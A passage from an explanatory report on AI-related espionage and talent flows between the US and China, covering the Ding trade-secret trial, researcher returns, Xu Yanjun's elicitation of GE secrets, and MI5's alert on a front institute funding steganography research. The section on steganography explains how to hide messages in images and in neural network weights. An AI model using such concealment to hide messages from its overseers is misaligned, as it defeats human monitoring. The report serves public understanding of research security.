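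Ding's lawyers also argued that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that prosecutors and Google were turning workplace rules into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that one of them told jurors Ding might have been a bad employee, but that this "is not a crime".

The explanation that the notes were a private memory aid is hard to accept, because someone who wanted one would have little reason to deny having another job or to sign a false statement about deleting files. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June 2026, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

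The defence had a stronger case on what happened to the files afterwards. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anybody, or had opened the notes after uploading them. The closest thing to a disclosure was a demonstration video that a MiraclePlus executive watched in August 2023. Prosecutors said it showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built.

In April 2025 Chhabria said he suspected that the same conduct would not have been prosecuted if the start-ups had been outside China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go to trial, and later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

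### Did the state court him?

The evidence doesn't suggest that the Chinese state courted Ding before he took the files. A commercial recruiter found him openings, and a private start-up, Rongshu, made the offer. Rongshu wanted what he knew about Google, but nothing at trial tied it to the government. When state bodies did become involved, Ding seems to have made most of the approaches.

The Shanghai programme is also unlikely to have prompted him to start copying, since he prepared the application seven months after the main uploads ended. The offer from Rongshu and the search for investors fit the dates of the uploads much better.

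He downloaded the files to his own laptop in the month he prepared the application, so the programme may have influenced him. But Google had also just questioned him and he was about to leave, which would explain the download equally well.

State policy probably mattered more through the market it created. Ding's pitch to investors cited a 2017 government plan for AI and newer rules that encouraged domestic chips and software. State-owned companies and local governments were among the obvious buyers for a large computing cluster. A founder could see this demand without any official contacting him, and a talent programme was another possible source of money. These prospects were an incentive to bring technology to China, but they are much weaker evidence of state direction than a contract or a message from an official would be.

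Ding's undeclared senior job at a company in a related business was a warning sign before autumn 2023. A lab that watched only for approaches by foreign officials would have found nothing until then.

### Documents and expertise

The documents in the charges fell into seven categories, which covered the design of Google's TPUs and the systems around them, its GPU machines, the software that runs both, and a custom network card with its software. Government experts testified that the material would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which Google had spent more than ten years building. None of the categories was for model weights or training recipes.

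No engineer could memorize 2,425 pages of specifications, so this part of the loss depended on copying. It is less clear how much the pages would have helped Zhisuan. TPU details are of limited use to a company that can't buy the chips, and the material on GPU clusters would probably have been more useful.

Ding's expertise was in making large clusters work, and he exaggerated it. A slide at the Beijing event described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips. He was a mid-level engineer at Google, and several Chinese employers had already passed him over. Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, doesn't suggest exceptional skill either.

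Ding could lawfully have taken whatever he knew to China. If he had resigned in May 2022 and left the files behind, Google would have had little to report to the FBI. The prosecution acknowledged in its opening argument that leaving Google to start a company in China was not a crime.

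## Song-Chun Zhu and the return of AI researchers to China

Unlike Ding, Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), left openly for China in 2020. There he went to work for the state.

### From UCLA to a state institute

Zhu grew up in Ezhou, in Hubei province, where his father kept a small grocery store. Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu* lists a first degree in China in 1991, a Harvard doctorate in 1996 and a full professorship in statistics and computer science at UCLA from 2006. He became known for his work in computer vision, which enables machines to interpret images.

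Peking University's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun return to China from US* (2020) announced that Zhu would lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university said it was also working with Beijing's city government and the central government to set up a separate institute with other leading universities. This became the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with Zhu as director. CSET describes it as a state-backed project that openly aims at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Its core team is made up of scientists with Chinese and American degrees.

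BIGAI has chosen not to build very large language models. In January 2025, Zhu argued that China should try several approaches at once, including models of human cognition and methods that learn from "small data", according to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. He left a university post in 2020, so he is unlikely to have known much about how companies train today's frontier models. China gained someone who could found an institute, attract staff to it and teach students. According to The Guardian's *‘I have to do it’* (2025), his ideas now shape undergraduate courses and inform policymakers.

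Zhu told the newspaper that he decided to leave in the summer of 2020. He was unhappy with the direction of AI research and with American politics, both progressive politics on campus and the national security campaigns of Donald Trump's first term. His family was also a factor, because China had recruited his younger daughter, a figure skater, in 2018 to compete for it at the Beijing Winter Olympics. NDTV's summary of the interview adds that tension between the two countries had made it harder for him to collaborate and raise funds in the United States, while China offered vast resources. Zhu gave these reasons five years later as head of a state-backed institute, so he might have played down China's offer.

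### The inquiry into his grants

In January 2024, Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives opened an investigation into Zhu's federal funding and asked UCLA, the NSF and the Defense Department for documents. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) relied on a Newsweek investigation, which found that Zhu had led projects with at least $30 million in federal grants. Newsweek also reported that the agencies kept funding him while he set up a parallel institute near Wuhan, took a post at a Beijing university with close military ties and joined a talent plan. The chairs also cited Zhu's statement that China would win the international technology competition if it led in "truly universal intelligence", and his comparison of the AI race to the race for the atomic bomb.

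These are allegations, and the chairs did not accuse Zhu of a crime. As McKenzie (2024) explains in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*, they wanted to know why the government had awarded the money. In 2021, after Zhu had left, the Office of Naval Research made two grants worth $1.2 million to a project he had once led, but this doesn't establish that any of the money reached him in Beijing.

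Zhu's earlier ties to China deserve more attention than his move there in 2020. He gave up his American post when he took the Chinese one, so he had no second employer to deceive. But while he was still at UCLA, his ties to the Wuhan institute and the talent plan could have given a Chinese body a claim on work funded by American taxpayers. Whether that was a problem depends on what he had signed and whether he had declared it, and the chairs' announcement covers neither point.

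### Where elite researchers work

Zhu is a prominent returnee, but one career can't show how common returning is. The most widely reported count comes from a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published in September 2026. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, China employed 27.1% of elite AI researchers in 2022 and the United States employed 46.4%. By 2025 China's share had risen to 40.6% and the American share had fallen to 34.2%.

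*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study that counts researchers as "elite" if they had a paper accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a highly selective machine learning conference. The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and the study traced more than 10,000 of these authors from their first degree to their current employer. The career histories came from details that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. The study uses the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin.

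This measures who does publishable research reasonably well, but it is a weaker guide to who can build a frontier model. It counts every co-author, including doctoral students, and leaves out the 60% of authors with incomplete histories. It also misses people who don't publish. Google was the top employer in the 2022 ranking, and Peking University and Tsinghua University now hold the first two places. Some of that change could come from American companies publishing less, since a lab that keeps its methods secret drops out of the count even if its researchers stay.

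Shares also don't show growth in the number of authors. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted only 1,428 papers in 2019, when 59% of sampled authors worked at American institutions. If the samples are representative, the number of authors in the United States rose from about 3,000 to nearly 9,000 by 2025, while the American share fell to 34%. By the same estimate, the number in China rose from a few hundred to about 10,000.

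The 2022 baseline is also a little uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang cite an earlier tally that put the American share that year at 42% and the Chinese share at 28%. From that baseline, the American share has fallen by 8 percentage points since 2022 instead of 12.

### Many graduates, few foreigners

In October 2026 a New York Times article seemed to contradict all this, but the ratio it reported comes from the same Carnegie data, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). The article, which The Straits Times ran as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite move. Over the previous two years China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants.

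The findings are consistent because they measure different things. A stock is the number of researchers in a country at a given time, and a flow is the number who move across its border. A country can build a large stock with hardly any inward flow if its universities train many researchers and most of them stay.

The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) has the figures to check this. In 2025, 57% of the elite group had a first degree from China, and 69% of those people worked there. In 2022 the figures were 46% and 57%. Multiplying each year's two percentages gives a rough breakdown of every 100 elite researchers.

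| Of every 100 elite researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 46 | 57 |
| First degree in China and working there | 26 | 39 |
| First degree elsewhere but working in China | about 1 | about 1 |
| All working in China | 27 | 41 |
| All working in the United States | 46 | 34 |

Almost all of China's gain therefore came from people who took their first degree in China, while the number from elsewhere barely changed. Rounding makes the third row uncertain, but its values can't be much above two in either year.

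The press accounts word the 30-to-1 ratio loosely, but it makes more sense as a comparison between Chinese graduates working in the United States and American graduates working in China than as a ratio of Chinese emigrants to returnees. It counts people who had moved at any time, so it reflects decades of migration and can't show how many moved in 2025.

The United States remains the leading destination for researchers who move abroad. Among researchers working there, the share with a Chinese undergraduate degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. But the country's share of all researchers in the field fell, so Chinese graduates could make up more of its researchers even while a smaller proportion of Chinese graduates went there.

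### How many come back

Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals, which is a better way to study returns. From a sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors, they took the 100 Chinese graduates then studying or working at American institutions and looked them up again in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

Ten is a small number, but several of those ten have had a lot of influence, which a headcount doesn't measure. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars and produced the Kimi models, which many American start-ups now use.

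More recent cohorts seem more willing to return. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites The Economist's finding that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. Among Chinese NeurIPS researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. These figures are consistent with the 87 who stayed, because Sheehan and Zhuang's group was already in America in 2019 and many of its members had since become professors or joined big companies. The 28% includes people who finished their degrees later and had less to give up.

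China can also produce strong researchers who have not studied or worked abroad. The Hoover Institution found that over half of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers had never held an affiliation outside China. It also found that most of those who trained in the United States had returned, but a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will contain few people who stayed in America. *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad* (Udesky, 2026) describes a similar trend across the sciences, with most of China's leading researchers spending their whole careers at home.

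### Tencent and Tsinghua

Yonglong Tian, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined Tencent, a private Chinese technology company, in July 2026. By September he was head of multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

The same month, Tsinghua University, a state institution, welcomed Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and had left the University of California, Berkeley. The Straits Times' *Nobel-winning US chemist will move to China to lead AI institute* (2026) reports that he will run an institute that uses AI to design new materials. Yaghi was born in Jordan and came to the United States at 15, so he is a foreign recruit, not a returnee. Tsinghua had made him an honorary professor, a relatively inexpensive form of courting,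 in 2022, four years before it hired him full time.

Tian's move counts as courting only if the state was acting through Tencent, and TechNode reports nothing to suggest that it was. But he has worked on the kinds of models that frontier labs want to protect, while Yaghi's expertise is in porous materials. A rule requiring researchers to report contact with foreign governments would cover Yaghi's honorary post but not Tian's job offer.

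Other well-known scientists have made similar moves. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first plant-identification app. The list is useful for finding cases, but it doesn't include people who moved the other way.

### Reasons for leaving

Researchers who return to China usually have several reasons, some to do with America and some with China. Since 2018 Chinese students have faced long visa delays, which left some unsure whether they could finish their degrees. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that many are wary of travelling because American officials might not let them back in. Suspicion after a series of prosecutions has added to the strain.

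Recent US policy has made it even harder for Chinese researchers to work in the United States. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the main work permit for foreign specialists, and has pushed for deep cuts to research budgets. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. Yu Xie, a Princeton professor quoted by Egypt Independent, said that Chinese universities see such changes as "a gift from Trump". Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) lists uncertain funding and closer scrutiny among the reasons Chinese academics are leaving.

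China has also become a better place to do AI research. Sheehan and Zhuang note that researchers had few chances to do leading work there five or ten years ago, but can now train frontier models at a Chinese company while working in their own language. Damien Ma told reporters that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI is "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. Chinese AI and chip firms are also giving engineers shares to keep them.

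These company offers may matter more in AI than any talent programme, since many returnees in the surveys Zwetsloot cited hadn't known about the government schemes. Zhu is an exception because he wanted to pursue an approach the industry had largely passed over, which a state institute could fund but a company probably wouldn't.

It's too early to blame the newest American policies for the shift between 2022 and 2025. Many people in the 2025 sample chose where to study or work several years earlier, so any effect of the fee and the budget cuts will show up in later counts. The delays and suspicion that began in 2018 had time to influence the figures, as did the growth of China's own AI industry, but the data can't separate their effects.

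### China's limits on leaving

China is also trying to keep the AI experts it has. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify it, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026). The Australian Computer Society said those affected include founders, researchers and executives, but the sources didn't specify how widely the limits apply.

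In late September Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the limits to some families, according to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must get permission even for short trips, though this isn't a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. Such travel controls used to apply mainly to managers of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. One cause of the change was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site.

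A published regulation took effect in the same month, on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) had announced it in July. Article 4, translated by the newsletter Sinocism, lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, read this narrowly, as requiring a violation and not just a particular occupation or employer.

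On that reading, Article 4 can't be the basis for the limits Bloomberg described, which apply to people because their work is important. Companies and officials could enforce those limits by other means, such as holding passports or making travel approval a condition of the job, but the reports don't explain how the limits work.

The limits could increase the number of researchers in China in the short run, because fewer can take jobs abroad, but they may also reduce the number who come back. Bloomberg's sources expect the list of restricted people to grow, and ambitious researchers may leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. Chinese researchers in California already cannot be sure that American officials would let them back in after a visit home, and those who take a senior post at Alibaba may need Beijing's approval to return for a visit.

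## Xu Yanjun: an invited talk arranged by an intelligence officer

No one has shown that an official asked Ding for the files he copied, but Xu Yanjun was himself an official seeking secrets. He was an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and in 2021 an American jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to steal aviation secrets. The case did not involve AI, but the trial record shows in unusual detail how an intelligence officer can use an invitation to give a talk, which most researchers would welcome.

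The fullest account is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Xu* (2024), which upheld the conviction on appeal. Most of the dated messages come from the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018), so they began as allegations. The jury later found Xu guilty on all four counts, although on the conspiracy counts it didn't have to agree on every individual act.

### The invitation

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and became deputy head of a division in Jiangsu province that collected science and technology intelligence. From 2013 he and his colleagues invited foreign aviation experts to give talks in China. Before each visit, local engineers from state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA) met Xu to learn what technology he wanted. They then met the visitor, and afterwards they assessed the value of the new information and worked out what to ask for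 next.

In March 2017 an NUAA official, Chen Feng, contacted a GE Aviation engineer on LinkedIn and invited him to speak at the university. The engineer specialised in the composite materials that GE uses instead of metal in its fan blades and their casings to make engines lighter. He had once wanted to be a professor, and in The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023) he recalled feeling honoured by the invitation. The free trip also let him attend a nephew's wedding and a college reunion.

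The engineer was supposed to ask GE's permission but didn't, because he expected the company to refuse. He told Chen that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information, but Chen still proposed a talk on the design and manufacture of GE's signature material, including its latest uses in engines. A few days later the engineer received a message about the trip, signed with Chen's name but sent from one of Xu's email accounts.

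The engineer built his slides from his doctoral work and published papers. He also downloaded five GE training files to his own laptop to save time. The files were export-controlled, so sending them abroad required a licence.

### The talk and the fee

In Nanjing, Chen introduced the engineer to Xu, who was posing as "Qu Hui", an official of a provincial science and technology association. Xu gave him a business card in that name and a box of tea. On 2 June the engineer spoke to a few dozen students and staff. When a student asked about the structure of a material in one of his pictures, he said it was GE's proprietary information and he couldn't discuss it.

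Chen then handed the engineer an envelope with $3,500 in cash to cover his travel and the talk, and the engineer understood that the money came from Xu. They had dinner with Xu and some professors. Xu told the engineer he was welcome to come back and speak again.

The engineer said he gave away no trade secrets, though he left his slides, some with GE's logo, on the university's computer and had to email a student to have them deleted. If the contact had ended there, it would have been hard to distinguish from a slightly careless academic visit.

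### What Xu asked for next

The FBI won't disclose how it learned of the trip. It alerted GE, and on 1 November 2017 GE's security staff and FBI agents questioned the engineer at work. He first claimed he had only seen friends and family. After several hours he admitted to the talk and agreed to help the FBI in return for a promise that he wouldn't face charges.

Bradley Hull, the agent who ran the case, described the next stage in *Tricked and Extradited* (2026), a SpyCast podcast interview. The engineer offered to give another talk at Chinese New Year, a date Hull chose because the university would be empty. As Hull had hoped, Chen passed the engineer on to Xu. From then on, the engineer mostly followed FBI scripts.

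In January 2018 Xu promised to find out from a research department "what technology is desired". He then asked for information on system specifications and the design process. With GE's cooperation, the engineer sent a two-page document labeled as proprietary. Xu sent back a list of technical questions about fan blades and their casings. When the engineer pointed out that some of them involved GE's commercial secrets, Xu said they would discuss those in person.

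Xu next asked for a list of every file on the engineer's work computer and explained how to make one. GE supplied a fabricated list. Xu called it "pretty good stuff" and asked the engineer to bring the computer to Europe, where GE was supposedly sending him. In March he wrote, "download more data and bring them back. Anything design related would work."

According to Hull, Xu planned to collect the laptop in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris. The FBI preferred Belgium because its law on economic espionage resembles the American one, which would make extradition easier. Xu had permission to visit the Netherlands and France but not Belgium, and he swore at the engineer before agreeing to meet there.

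### Arrest, conviction and exchange

Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague in Brussels on 1 April 2018. Xu was carrying blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. Police also found a handwritten page of questions about GE's fan blades. That October, Belgium extradited Xu to the United States, where he became the first extradited Chinese intelligence officer to stand trial.

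Xu's lawyers argued that the FBI had set a trap, according to WCPO's *GE Aviation leaders testify against accused Chinese spy* (2021). The argument has some weight because every request for GE documents in the indictment came after the talk, once the engineer had begun working for the FBI. But Xu chose what to ask for, and he had been running such visits for years. Before a 2014 visit, he reminded a colleague that the expert didn't know his real identity and added, "Do not mention about the materials."

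Xu also claimed that he wanted only open information. The appeal judges pointed out that someone who wanted that would not have needed a false name or a cover story, and would not have told the engineer to pick a meeting place where his colleagues wouldn't see him.

The jury convicted Xu on 5 November 2021, and a year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Fortune (2022) reported that prosecutors had wanted 25 years and that the defence thought the time he had already served was enough. GE had suspended the engineer and then fired him.

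Xu served less than seven years, including time in custody before trial. President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 as part of an exchange, according to Fox News' *Biden commutes nearly 1,500 sentences, pardons 39*. China released three Americans, and the United States released three Chinese prisoners, including a student Xu had recruited as an agent in Chicago.

### Why the questions matter more than the slides

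Xu's engineers were practising elicitation. The FBI's brochure on the technique, preserved in cyberwar.nl's *FBI web page and brochure on elicitation techniques (copied from FBI.gov)* (2015), describes it as "usually non-threatening, easy to disguise, deniable, and effective". A company can check a speaker's slides before a trip, but not the answers the speaker will give to questions. Listeners can also ask for the specific information they lack, which the speaker may have left out of the slides.

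Staying polite through repeated questions is also tiring. James Gaylord, a retired FBI agent, told The New York Times about scientists whose employers had approved every slide. After their talks, students crowded round them and kept pushing for more sensitive details, until some speakers began "answering around the edges".

Other techniques don't require a question. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency (DCSA, 2021) warns contractors about people who make a false statement so that an expert will correct it. Others flatter the expert or share a confidence, hoping for one in return.

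Xu still needed the engineer's laptop, but an officer seeking an algorithmic insight could get it from conversation alone. After a researcher's talk on a published training method, for example, someone might ask why the team didn't use a popular alternative. The researcher could naturally answer, "We tried it, and it didn't work at scale," and so disclose the result.

### Small payments and obligation

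The case of Arthur Gau, an engineer at the American company Honeywell, is better evidence that the method works than the GE engineer's case, because Gau handed over sensitive material without the FBI's involvement. Proto Thema's *A Chinese spy wanted GE’s secrets but the US got China’s instead* reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg article that tells his story.

Gau had given talks at NUAA for years. A man who called himself Little Zha, and who FBI agents believed was Xu's superior, paid Gau's airfares and in 2003 treated Gau and his mother to a river cruise. When Zha eventually offered money for information about Honeywell projects, Gau ignored him, and the invitations stopped. Zha got back in touch in 2014 and later introduced Gau to Xu, who pressed $3,000 in cash on him in a hotel room in 2016. Gau tried to give it back but in the end kept it.

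The following year Gau emailed slides containing algorithms and design data for Honeywell's auxiliary power units, the small engines that supply an aircraft with power on the ground, then lectured on them privately in a hotel room. "Because of the payment, I felt obligated," he told a judge. WCPO reported that Xu gave him another $5,000 for that visit. Gau pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence.

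Sums like these are tiny compared with what Honeywell spent developing the information, but they were meant to make it awkward to refuse. In *Joint address by MI5 and FBI Heads* (McCallum and Wray, 2022), Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, quoted his agency's 1990 advice that Chinese intelligence officers patiently cultivate a friendship to create "a debt of obligation", until the target finds it difficult to refuse a favour.

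McCallum also described a British aviation expert who was approached online and went through what looked like a normal recruitment process. He travelled to China twice, where his hosts entertained him, then asked him for detailed technical information on military aircraft and paid him for it. Intelligence officers were running the supposed company. MI5 then stepped in, but McCallum didn't name the man or mention any prosecution, so this is the agency's account, not a court finding. The man was offered a job instead of a lecture, but here too the hospitality came before the sensitive request.

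### Telling a harmful invitation from an ordinary one

Most of what happened to the GE engineer before he flew home also happens on innocent visits. The middle column below is a judgement, since nobody seems to have collected figures.

| Feature | Found in ordinary visits? | When it appeared in the GE case |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger makes contact online | Often | March 2017 |
| The host pays for travel and a fee | Often | The visit |
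| Gifts, dinner and an invitation to return | Often | The visit |
| Someone asks about details the speaker left out | Often | The talk |
| The host wants a talk on the employer's product, not the speaker's own research | Sometimes | Before the visit |
| Someone outside the university pays, in cash | Sometimes | The visit |
| The contact asks for specific information on behalf of unnamed others | Rarely | January 2018 |
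| The contact carries on after a confidentiality warning | Rarely | February 2018 |
| The contact wants file lists, a work laptop or a discreet meeting | Almost never | February–March 2018 |

The clearest difference was Xu's false identity, which the engineer couldn't see. Checking the host wouldn't have helped much either, because NUAA is a real university and Chen appears to have been a real official there.

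The common features make poor warnings, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose one invitation in 200 is harmful, and 60% of harmful invitations start with a message from a stranger online, compared with 30% of ordinary ones. Such a message raises the chance of harm only from 0.5% to about 1%. If half of harmful invitations lead to a request for an employer's files, compared with one in 1,000 ordinary ones, that request raises the chance from 0.5% to more than 70%.

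Family ties to China are a poor warning sign for the same reason. Xu generally targeted people with connections to the country, but many scientists have such connections and receive ordinary invitations. A lab that treated the connection itself as suspicious would mostly investigate innocent people, and it would have missed the French project manager whose laptop Xu's network infected with malware.

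The most useful test is probably to set a limit and see how the host reacts. An ordinary host will usually drop a subject on hearing that it is confidential. Xu instead proposed discussing it in person, and Zha's invitations stopped when Gau ignored his request. The test's weakness is that it comes only after the speaker has accepted the hospitality.

Telling an employer about an invitation early lets someone else notice that the proposed topic is oddly close to a product. GE required this, but the engineer didn't do it because he assumed the company would refuse. He said it was difficult to get approval even for conferences in the United States. A company that refuses almost every request may hear about fewer invitations, including the ones it most needs to know about.

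### Is there an AI case?

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an intelligence officer approaching an AI researcher through a talk or conference. The nearest recent example happened by email. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (October 2026) described messages that proposed AI collaborations and then led their targets to password-stealing websites. Fewer than ten people received them, according to the security company Proofpoint.

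A case in Germany may turn out to be closer. The Epoch Times (2026), a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government, reported that German police arrested a couple in May 2026 on suspicion of spying for China. It later reported that the couple had allegedly used academic exchange and talent cooperation as cover. A partisan paper is a weak source for these suspicions.

The lack of a proven AI case isn't very reassuring. The FBI had much of its evidence against Xu only because he had backed up his iPhone to Apple's servers, where it found his personnel form and a diary of his meetings. A more careful officer would have left much less evidence. And if an officer wanted only a few answers over dinner, there might be no stolen file to find.

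## The Chinese institute that MI5 says funds research for spies

On 30 September 2026 MI5 accused the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) of funding academic work for the MSS, and said that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had contributed. The former MSS officer Xu Yanjun had to meet his targets or at least write to them, but an intelligence service that pays for research may not need to.

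MI5 made the accusation in an Espionage Alert, a notice that warns of a particular threat. It had never independently published one before, according to the Reuters report *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (AsiaOne, 2026). A November 2025 alert about Chinese agents posing as headhunters was for members of Parliament.

### What MI5 alleges

In an alert quoted in *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), MI5 says the "primary purpose" of CGTRI is to fund research that "directly improves MSS technical capability" for espionage. The projects covered AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography, which means hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph. MI5 also says that CGTRI obscured its "very strong ties" to the MSS, so many universities and academics dealt with it in good faith. Some academics may not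 have known that CGTRI was funding the project.

Some press reports went further than MI5. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) says all of the academics contributed "unknowingly", but MI5 says only that some may have been unaware of the funder. The Guardian, as summarised in China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), reported that CGTRI had given money to 100 or more academics. MI5 says only that they contributed to projects CGTRI funded, which an unpaid co-author could also do. The figure therefore counts the people MI5 connects with the projects, and the number who took money or were deceived could be much smaller.

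MI5 seems to have published little of its evidence. The press accounts of the alert don't name a project, a sum of money or a date, or explain how MI5 established the tie to the MSS. The Guardian reported that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence, and that some academics received honours as well as research money. That would be much more serious than writing a paper anyone can read, but the claim about sensitive information comes from a newspaper's account of what MI5 believes. The reports mention no charges against any academic, and no court has tested MI5's case as an American jury tested the case against Xu.

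### How the funder stays out of sight

An academic can work on a CGTRI project without signing anything or receiving any money. Suppose Helen, a professor of computer vision at a British university, has a former doctoral student who now runs a laboratory at a Chinese university. The laboratory gets a CGTRI grant to study hidden messages in images. The money goes to the Chinese university and pays for two doctoral students and some computing time.

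The former student then suggests a joint paper. Helen proposes a better method, comments on the results in a few video calls and rewrites the draft, and in return she becomes a co-author. There is no contract or payment for her own university to check. The Chinese university and the research are both real, and her former student might not know about the MSS either.

The part-time contracts that the NSF published were easier to detect, because each recruit had signed a document that an employer could ask to see. Earlier British measures would also have missed Helen's project. McCallum and Wray said that Britain had tightened its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects, and that more than 50 students with links to the Chinese military had left. This vetting does not cover a co-author who stays in China.

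CGTRI's name may still appear in print, since journals usually ask authors to list their funders. But the Chinese co-author would probably supply the funding line, and the name sounds like any other state research institute's. MI5 notes that some people translate it as the China Academy of General Technology, so the Chinese name, 中国通用技术研究院, is a safer search term. Times Higher Education describes CGTRI as part of a state-owned conglomerate, which the other reports don't mention. If so, CGTRI would have looked even more like an ordinary corporate sponsor.

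Simpson (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*, that the Sheffield Tribune, a local newspaper, had found three CGTRI-funded papers involving a Sheffield professor. This is good evidence that CGTRI paid for research with British participants, and that outsiders could find this out once they had a name to look for. It doesn't establish that the MSS controlled the institute, or that the professor knew who was paying.

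Universities are in a weaker position than a reporter who already has a name to investigate. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that the ultimate source of an overseas partner's money is very hard to trace.

### Why spies care about steganography

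Encryption makes a message unreadable, but anyone watching can still see that two people are exchanging secrets. *Overview of steganography on multimedia* (2022), a Chinese survey of the field, says encryption is therefore no longer enough, because large-scale data analysis can draw intelligence from the circumstances of a message without reading it. Steganography also hides the message's existence, which may be the most dangerous part for an agent abroad.

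A simple version works on a black-and-white photograph. A computer stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. The sender makes each number even to encode a 0 or odd to encode a 1, which changes the brightness by at most one step, too little for the eye to notice. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels could carry a million bits, or about 20,000 words.

A message that long would leave statistical traces that software can detect, so much of the research is about altering fewer pixels. One classic code hides three bits in seven pixels by altering at most one of them. It numbers the pixels from 1 to 7, writes the numbers of the odd-valued pixels in binary and adds them without carrying. The result is always between 0 and 7, which is enough to represent three bits, and changing one well-chosen pixel can turn it into any other number in that range. The code alters fewer than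 one pixel on average, compared with one and a half if the three bits were written directly.

According to the 2022 survey, deep learning has produced new ways to hide messages in images, sound, video and text. *Overview of neural network model steganography* (2026) covers a newer idea, hiding the message inside an AI model, and methods for detecting such messages. A neural network contains far more numbers than it needs, so a sender can store data in the spare capacity, either while training the model or by altering it afterwards. People often download models from public websites, so a file like this might attract little attention.

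Neither survey has any reported connection to CGTRI. Chinese researchers published both openly in an academic journal, though MI5 lists their subject as useful for espionage. An academic invited to work on steganography would have had no reason to find the topic itself suspicious.

### What a funder gains from research that anyone can read

If Helen's paper is going to appear in a journal, paying for it probably still gives the MSS three advantages over waiting to read it. These are inferences, because MI5 has not said in any detail what the MSS received.

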